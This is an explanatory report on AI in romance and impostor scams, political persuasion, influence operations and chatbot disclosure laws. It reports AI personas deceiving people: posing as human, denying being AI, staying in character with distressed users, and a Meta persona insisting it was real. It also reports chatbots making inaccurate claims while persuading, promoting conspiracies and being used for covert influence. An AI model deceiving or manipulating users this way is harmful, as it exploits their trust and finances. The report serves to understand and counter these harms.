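Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five scam victims and 145 insiders. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had survived trafficking, and 30 more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Crime syndicates hold many of the low-level workers in compounds in Southeast Asia and threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas.

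In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The proportion may differ elsewhere, but 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers between workers. Once a victim trusts the persona, a senior scammer takes over to get the money.

The first two stages suit a language model because they consist largely of scripted text conversations. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the conversation so far. Scammers also used face-swapping software for short video calls. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper.

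The Associated Press found a similar mix of forced labour and AI. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month, using software built on American AI models.

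Cost may soon stop being an obstacle to scammers using AI personas. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) used a simulated online environment to compare the cost of AI agents with that of scam-centre workers. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, cut the cost by more than 90%. Very small models were not capable enough, and the safety features of the most advanced models remained effective. The simulation estimated the cost of the conversations but did not measure how many real people would pay.

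Some operators have already moved most of the chatting to commercial AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, its more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, for tasks the personas could not do, such as live video calls. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character.

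Many attempts still fail. OpenAI banned one romance-baiting operation and reported that some targets recognized the scam or told the scammers to leave them alone, while other conversations mentioned transactions worth thousands of dollars. But if AI makes each attempt almost free, a scammer can profit even when a much larger share of attempts fail.

### A week of texting with an undisclosed AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust without a human operator. They recruited volunteers, mostly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI playing a human character. On the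 last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Twenty-two people completed the experiment. They trusted the AI more than the human, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection, but its lead in reliability was not statistically significant. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which one described as "a very good listener".

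The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about 10 people) to install its app, compared with 18% (about 4) for the human partner. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, so some people may simply have preferred the AI's app.

The human partners were probably less persuasive than real scammers, who have months of practice and may face punishment if they fail. Another 10 people enrolled but dropped out, citing a lack of time or interest, so those who stayed may have been unusually keen on chatting. The finding on trust is stronger than the finding on the app, but it still comes from only 22 people.

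When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the truth. Participants may also have been able to tell the two apart earlier but had no reason to try, in which case a warning during the conversation might have helped.

### From a harmless app to someone's savings

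The 46% figure does not predict how many people would hand over their savings, because installing an app takes a minute and costs nothing. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a better reason to think the request was safe than they would have with a stranger recommending an investment without a university's backing.

But real scammers also usually start with a small request. They let the victim see a profit and then ask for more, so agreeing to a minor request can lead to a large loss. They also have much longer than seven days, and they look for people who are lonely and trusting. Most of the volunteers had university degrees and may have known more about online deception than a typical target.

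The experiment therefore suggests that AI could take over much of the trust-building, which is most of the work in a scam. It did not test the final stage, when the scammer has to respond to a frightened victim's objections, invent transactions and move the money. Insiders considered this stage too important to hand over to software.

### Cloned voices, false relatives and false officials

Some scammers impersonate a person the victim already knows, so they don't need weeks of conversation to build a relationship, as a romance scammer does. They can use voice-cloning software, which imitates a particular person's voice from recordings. A woman might get a call that sounds like her grandson, who says he has been arrested and needs bail money within the hour. Her fear leaves her little time to think. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI has warned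 that deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video) are becoming harder to detect, especially when a scammer makes the victim panic.

AI video can also make an invented lover more convincing. In October 2026, twin brothers from Ghana and an American woman admitted to a $9 million dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video, according to Money Talks News' *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (2026). Their victims lived in 25 US states, Germany and Austria.

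Some scam personas rely on affection, while others, such as false officials, rely on authority. Schneier (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams*, quotes OpenAI's description of a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for both. Some members posed as romantic partners, and others posed as law enforcement and demanded fines for serious crimes.

Fraud victims are attractive targets for scammers posing as officials. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that several accounts used OpenAI's models to pose as law firms and American law enforcement when contacting fraud victims. Such "recovery" scammers, who promise to get the lost money back, cost victims an estimated $1.4 billion in 2025. In one scheme, they impersonated staff of the FBI centre that collects fraud complaints.

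Scammers can impersonate others without an AI persona, for example by sending everyone the same text message. Reports of government impostors rose by 40% in 2025, which the FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, attributes partly to texts about unpaid road tolls.

### How much money do people lose?

In 2025, the most recent full year with American figures, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.9 billion and the FTC recorded $15.9 billion. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Adding the two totals could therefore count some losses twice.

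The FTC's total includes $3.5 billion lost to impostors of all kinds. ICIJ (2026), an international network of investigative journalists, cites FTC figures of more than 70,000 reports of romance scams and $1.47 billion in losses. These figures cover only reported losses. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites an FTC estimate that consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, including unreported losses.

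In 2025 the FBI began tracking complaints that mention AI. The table compares the total losses reported to IC3 with the AI-related losses given in SecureWorld's *FBI* and PPC Land, based on data from the same year.

| Type of fraud | All losses | Losses labelled AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
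| Tech or customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All reported internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

These figures do not isolate the effect of AI. The label depends on what victims noticed and reported, so it misses cases where the victim never learned that a model wrote the love letters. The FBI believes that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. But some people whose complaints mention AI would have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use it.

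The $19 million figure for romance fraud is particularly hard to interpret because AI-written text is difficult to recognize, and a romance-baiting scam that ends in a fake investment may be counted as investment fraud. The AI-related total also includes losses to cloned voices, forged documents and fake videos, not just chatbot personas.

### What helps victims?

Telling victims that they are being deceived may not be enough. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes Jean Booth, who was waiting for her boyfriend Donnie to fly in. They had never met or spoken on the phone, and part of her knew he would not come. Hours later he messaged that he was stuck and in danger, and asked her for money again. Accepting the truth would have meant losing the relationship. Some users of companion apps similarly grieve for a character they know is artificial.

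Someone outside the relationship can find it easier to check the facts. Levine eventually gave his nephew, a software engineer, access to his trading account, and the nephew quickly found that it was fake. The nephew had no attachment to Daisy, and he examined the account instead of trying to judge her character. One case can't show how often this works, but it suggests that involving a relative or friend before making a payment may help.

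The FTC advises people never to send money to someone they have not met in person. People can follow this rule without working out whether the other person is an AI. Asking the persona directly doesn't help, because the models Gressel and colleagues tested denied being AI every time while in their scam character. A video call doesn't prove honesty either, since the face may be swapped or belong to a real person the scammer has hired.

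Practising with a simulated scammer has helped people recognize common tactics, but no trial has shown that it protects them from a real one.

### What can platforms and banks detect?

Commercial safety filters failed to recognize simulated romance-baiting conversations in tests by Gressel and colleagues, because friendly talk looks innocent. Asking about someone's day is usually harmless, but it looks more suspicious when the person asking has declared love within a week, refused to meet and started recommending investments.

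Newer detectors therefore examine how a conversation develops. The system in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses GPT-4o to assign messages to one of seven stages of a romance scam, then explains the stage and gives advice. Even without earlier messages for context, it correctly classified 13 of 14 messages from one late stage. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and doesn't show how often the system would mistake an honest partner for a scammer.

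Labels that expose a chatbot's tactics during the conversation could help people resist scams. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, such labels greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. The participants had no long attachment to the chatbot, however, so the labels might work less well on someone in love.

A scam detector also needs to use information from weeks earlier. In a case reported in 2025, a French woman lost €830,000 to a scammer who used AI to pose as Brad Pitt over a long period. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that uses summaries to keep track of long conversations. Such conversations may contain family histories, financial details and intimate confessions, so a company that scans them creates a privacy risk.

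False alarms are another problem for scam detectors. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 scams and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong. A gentle warning might be acceptable at that rate, but automatically blocking people would not be.

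Platforms can reduce this problem by looking at accounts as well as messages. One operator running thousands of affectionate profiles on a service advertised as human is strong evidence of fraud, even if each profile looks ordinary on its own. Anthropic banned the dating-app studio's accounts and worked with other AI companies to disrupt the studio's use of their models.

Bank transfers accounted for the largest reported losses in the FTC's data, followed by cryptocurrency. Banks have trouble detecting these scams because the victim often makes the payment herself, so checking the customer's identity does not reveal the fraud. A bank could delay a large first payment to a new recipient and ask the customer about it, although the scammer may have told her what to say.

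Banks can also look at where the money is going. Scammers often move it through mule accounts, which belong to people they have recruited to receive and pass on stolen funds, sometimes without those people knowing. Researchers are building AI decoys that could help find these accounts. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that poses as a victim and keeps scammers talking so that investigators can study their methods on a large scale.

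*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* predicts an arms race in which scammers use AI to screen out decoys and defenders make the decoys more convincing. But if a decoy gets the details of a mule account in time, the bank can block payments to it, even from a customer who still trusts the scammer.

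## Can AI personas spread propaganda?

When researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a political position, the chatbot can shift their views by several points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes, though most of the effect fades within months. Governments and private contractors already use AI to write posts under the names of people who don't exist. Most of the networks that AI companies have exposed reached small audiences, and nobody knows how many minds they changed.

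### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In the largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the set-up to find out what made the models more persuasive. In the average set-up, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation.

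| Change to the set-up | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
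| Personalization | 0.4 |

Personalization made little difference even when the software had each person's age, politics and reasons for their view. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A chatbot already responds to whatever the person writes, so a profile may add little.

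Instructing the model to supply evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when told to supply evidence, the later version of GPT-4o was less accurate, with 62% of its claims correct compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points. With those settings, the model made about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven were inaccurate, compared with fewer than six claims and about one error in the average set-up.

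The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, because telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. An operator could therefore mislead people unintentionally by asking for as many facts as possible. It is also unclear whether this persuasion is rational, since few people could examine 22 claims in nine minutes.

### Experiments during real elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025) tested chatbots on real election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Likely Trump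 voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. Bailey and Torres (*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025) put this at roughly four times the average effect of political adverts in the previous two elections.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. Here too, chatbots were more persuasive when they could use facts. The share of Canadians who intended to vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 points when the chatbot was told to avoid facts and evidence. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although all were told to stay factual.

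Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so this was open advocacy rather than covert propaganda. Each participant also heard from only one side. In the American experiment, the Harris chatbot raised the share intending to vote for her by 2.1 points, and the Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4. If both campaigns had used such chatbots on the same scale, much of the effect might have cancelled out. David Rand, a senior author, also noted in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that people may not vote as they say they will.

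### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

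The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate. These were text chats between strangers, so a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep might do better against AI.

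Among people who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months after their conversation, most of the effect had gone. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chatbot conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Google DeepMind's evaluation found a smaller difference, but it compared the chatbot with one-sided cards rather than a neutral conversation.

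Of the eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but produced the fewest signatures. In an exploratory analysis, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A propagandist may therefore gain more by mobilizing sympathizers than by converting opponents, and an experiment that measures only opinions would not detect this.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

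The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Someone who thought the Twin Towers could not have collapsed from fire, for example, might read that steel loses much of its strength well before it melts. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

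Others have since repeated the finding. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues work even when people think they're talking to a human, so trust in machines can't be the whole explanation.

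These effects lasted longer than those on political opinions. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory often depends on a few factual claims, and someone who learns that they are false may have little reason to believe them again. A view on immigration or tax also depends on values, and people hear new arguments about it in the news every week.

Chatbots can also promote conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, but this protection depends on the operator choosing to give that instruction.

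### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people noticed immediately. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be more subtle. Velez and colleagues tested whether subtler influence would work.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would come up naturally, and they kept this up for eight weeks. Other users had the same chatbot without that instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

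The hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support. The smaller shift could be due to chance.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had seen the chatbot mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The estimated effect on people whom the arguments did reach was also small, at 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a full discussion.

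The targeted users were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing more of them.

This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, and it suggests that the other experiments overstate how much a chatbot could influence people who haven't come to discuss politics. However, the researchers gave the chatbot restrained instructions and tested an assistant rather than a companion. A companion character can bring up politics over dinner as naturally as a partner might. No comparable experiment shows whether its users would be easier to influence.

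### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind with a "delta". In April 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been posting AI-written comments there for months. According to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, the researchers had used 13 accounts and told nobody on the forum.

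Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, posing as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. According to iAfrica, the researchers wrote in a draft of the results that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, measured by deltas, and that users never raised concerns that AI might have written them.

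The draft is weak evidence about propaganda. People come to this forum to hear opposing arguments, and a delta doesn't show whether someone still holds the new view a week later. The researchers also compared their accounts with whoever else commented, rather than with people trying equally hard to persuade. The combined figure for all the comments can't show how much the invented histories contributed. The finding that nobody raised concerns is more informative, because it comes from a large public forum whose members are used to scrutinizing arguments.

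Readers can look up a statistic, but they can't check an AI persona's claim to have survived an assault, and most would think it cruel to ask. They may therefore give a false life story more weight than an anonymous argument. Someone who replied with their own experience would have confided in a fictional person.

Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*) and threatened legal action. The moderators complained to the university. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it (Retraction Watch, 2025, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*). The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the subject was so important that it was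 "crucial to conduct a study of this kind" (eWeek, *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*).

A university ethics committee had approved the project. After the complaint, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The university later said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had run the study (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

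The researchers' argument has some merit, because people who know they may meet an AI will be more suspicious than usual. But Velez and colleagues told participants that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, and still tested hidden persuasion. The Zurich team also didn't need to invent a survivor of sexual assault to find out whether AI can argue well.

### Documented influence operations

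An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Much of what outsiders know about AI's use in these operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. These companies can see what an operator asked for and sometimes match it to posts online. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) rate several operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the material spreads.

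| Operation | False identities | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", in support of an alleged Russian cult leader | Argentinian news pages and commenters | A few hundred followers per page; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", against Western countries in Africa | "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic with no traceable existence | Up to about 3,000 followers per page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
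| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Accounts on X and Telegram with no stated link to Rybar | From 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute, favourable to Russia | A think tank with a list of famous experts | Few views for most posts; 10,000–20,000 followers on some Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The batch of posts in Fish Food is the closest thing to a natural experiment. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. The same model wrote both, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

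AI makes it easy to produce more posts, but not to get people to read them. The instructions for Trolling Stone required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A hundred such accounts would publish 60,000 posts a month. If each post got ten views, they would get 600,000 views in total. Four tweets as popular as the most viewed one in Fish Food would get the same number.

The two operations with the highest ratings got around this by using audiences that others had built. Dr Godsin had few followers, but newspapers published his articles, and their readers had no obvious reason to doubt him. One convincing expert may therefore be more useful to a propagandist than thousands of commenters. The Burke Institute seems to have taken the same approach. It claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copied from other publications.

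The ratings measure how far material travelled, not whether anyone believed it. They also cover only operations that a company caught. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement after ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user's later reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They described a programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the programme's own computers, where American companies could not see how the models were used.

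Besides trying to persuade people, that programme's staff filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, forged documents and posed as American officials to intimidate critics. A critic who stops posting out of fear has been harmed, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of accounts, probably from China. One tactic was to invent Americans and Chinese immigrants who encouraged an influencer's criticism of the United States (OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026)). Such encouragement may lead the influencer to write more critical posts, which real followers would then see without encountering a fake account.

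The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI-generated material can be as effective as human writing in experiments, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread.

### Coordinated groups of AI accounts

Older networks of fake accounts are fairly easy to spot because they post the same words at the same time. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of networks in which each account has its own memory, history and style, while software coordinates the accounts towards a shared goal. They could join a community, talk about ordinary things for months, and test which messages work.

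Suppose a company wants a town to accept a waste incinerator. One AI persona in the local parents' group asks whether the health fears are exaggerated. A second, who has spent weeks swapping recipes there, says she used to worry too. A third, posing as a retired engineer, explains the filters. The real parents may conclude that most of their neighbours have stopped objecting, even if no single message is very persuasive. Experiments with one chatbot and one person can't measure this social pressure.

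Some of the components already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a service that sold political influence to clients. Its operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share real people's posts, based on the account's political persona. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seem to have cared more about keeping accounts going than about attracting attention, so view counts would understate what they were trying to do.

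Even convincing personas may reveal that they are coordinated if their accounts share software, payment details or working hours. Once a platform bans a persona with a long history, replacing it takes months. But a platform that looks harder for such accounts will also suspend some real people, such as members of a campaign group who all post on the evening of their meeting.

Researchers could measure the effect of a swarm without repeating what happened in Zurich. They could recruit volunteers for several copies of a private social network, warn them that some members might be artificial, and add coordinated AI accounts to a random half of the copies. They could then compare volunteers in the two halves to see whether a false majority changes their opinions or their guesses about what everyone else thinks.

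## Which safeguards are required, and do they work?

Several American states and the EU now require chatbots to tell users they are AI. Some states also require chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and from 2027 California and New York will restrict how companion chatbots behave towards children. Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to do little to reduce its influence, since most already know. Telling them what the chatbot was trying to achieve worked much better in one experiment. The case for age checks, crisis referral and time limits is still based more on reasoning than on trials.

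### The main rules

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that 2025 was the first year in which several states introduced or passed bills aimed specifically at chatbots. Two of the resulting laws, California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025) and New York's AI companion law (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025), protect adults as well as children.

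Both states added children's laws in 2026. California's is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and its text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October.

| Rule | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | February 2025 (manipulation), August 2026 (disclosure) | No manipulation that causes significant harm; tell people they are dealing with an AI |
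| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; crisis referral |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI notice if users could be misled; crisis referral; extra protection for known minors |
| New York children's law | 1 January 2027 | Age checks; no "unsafe" companion features for under-18s |
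| Adam's Law | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Age checks, time limits, parental controls and limits on what a chatbot may write to a child |

The laws do not all cover the same chatbots. California's definition includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026) expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots. New York's companion law applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. ChatGPT could therefore count as a companion chatbot in California but not in New York. This gap is large because much emotional use of AI involves general-purpose chatbots.

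### Saying that the speaker is an AI

New York requires a notice that the user is talking to an AI at the start of an interaction, but at most once a day. California requires one only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. The EU similarly requires one unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to an AI.

These notices most help people who would otherwise be deceived, such as customers of a dating service that passes off AI personas as real women. But an operator whose business depends on that deception is likely to ignore the rule. People who download a companion app usually know what it is. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas that very few users are unaware that they are talking to an AI, and that knowing "doesn't change how our brain works in response". Her research was still under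 way.

Experiments on persuasion support her. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, but the labels had no detectable effect on how far people's views moved. The chatbots that shifted voters' opinions in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments were also identified as AI.

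*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from an AI. This does not show that telling users they are talking to an AI would prevent attachment over months of conversation. In the experiments on loneliness, 15 minutes with a companion that people knew was an AI helped about as much as the same time with another person.

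Telling people they are talking to an AI also does not reliably make them more careful with their secrets. Some people reveal more to a computer because they do not expect it to judge them. A notice that also said who stores the conversation might give them a better reason to hold back.

A persona can also make a notice ineffective by contradicting it. Meta's "Big sis Billie" insisted that she was real, even though a label identified her messages as AI-generated, and a confused man set out to visit her. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. SB 243 requires the notice for adults but no such measures.

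### Reminders every three hours

New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that a single notice may not be enough, because people can know that something is an AI and still start to treat it like a human. He said an interruption may curb their growing attachment. New York has required reminders at least every three hours since 5 November 2025 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). SB 243 requires them for users the operator knows are minors, and also requires a suggestion to take a break.

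Most users will never see a three-hour reminder. Even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI study averaged less than half an hour a day with ChatGPT. Someone can become attached to a character through a 20-minute conversation every night without triggering the reminder.

Very heavy users would see many reminders that the chatbot is not human, but these may not address their problem. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours about his supposed mathematical discovery, so he would have seen about 100 reminders at a rate of one every three hours. His mistake was about the mathematics, so a suggestion to show the work to a mathematician, or to ask a different chatbot in a new conversation, would have been more relevant.

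Reminders could also do harm. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, so the reminder tells them nothing useful. A lonely person may also find it painful to hear that the one who seems to care cannot be with them. This warning is based on reasoning, not on a measured effect. The same reminder might annoy or upset some users and help others stop chatting and go to bed.

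Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users of AI companions to get no reminder, a reminder that the character is an AI, or a suggestion to stop chatting that doesn't mention what the character is. They would need to measure distress right after the message and attachment weeks later, and to include people who are already lonely. An average across all users could hide harm to that group.

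California's reminders for minors also appear to lapse for six months. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's provisions for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the notices that replace them don't start until 1 July. Operators will still have to notify anyone who could be misled, and they may keep the old reminders voluntarily.

### Exposing what the chatbot wants

Fuller disclosure includes the chatbot's purpose. The best evidence that this can protect people is the experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which people sought advice from a covertly manipulative chatbot. They moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief it was promoting, but only 3.3 points when the chat window exposed its tactics and hidden incentives.

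The labels appeared after the chatbot's third reply. A notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and tags marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and which incentive it served. An earlier version listed everything in a permanent panel beside the chat, but pilot participants found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

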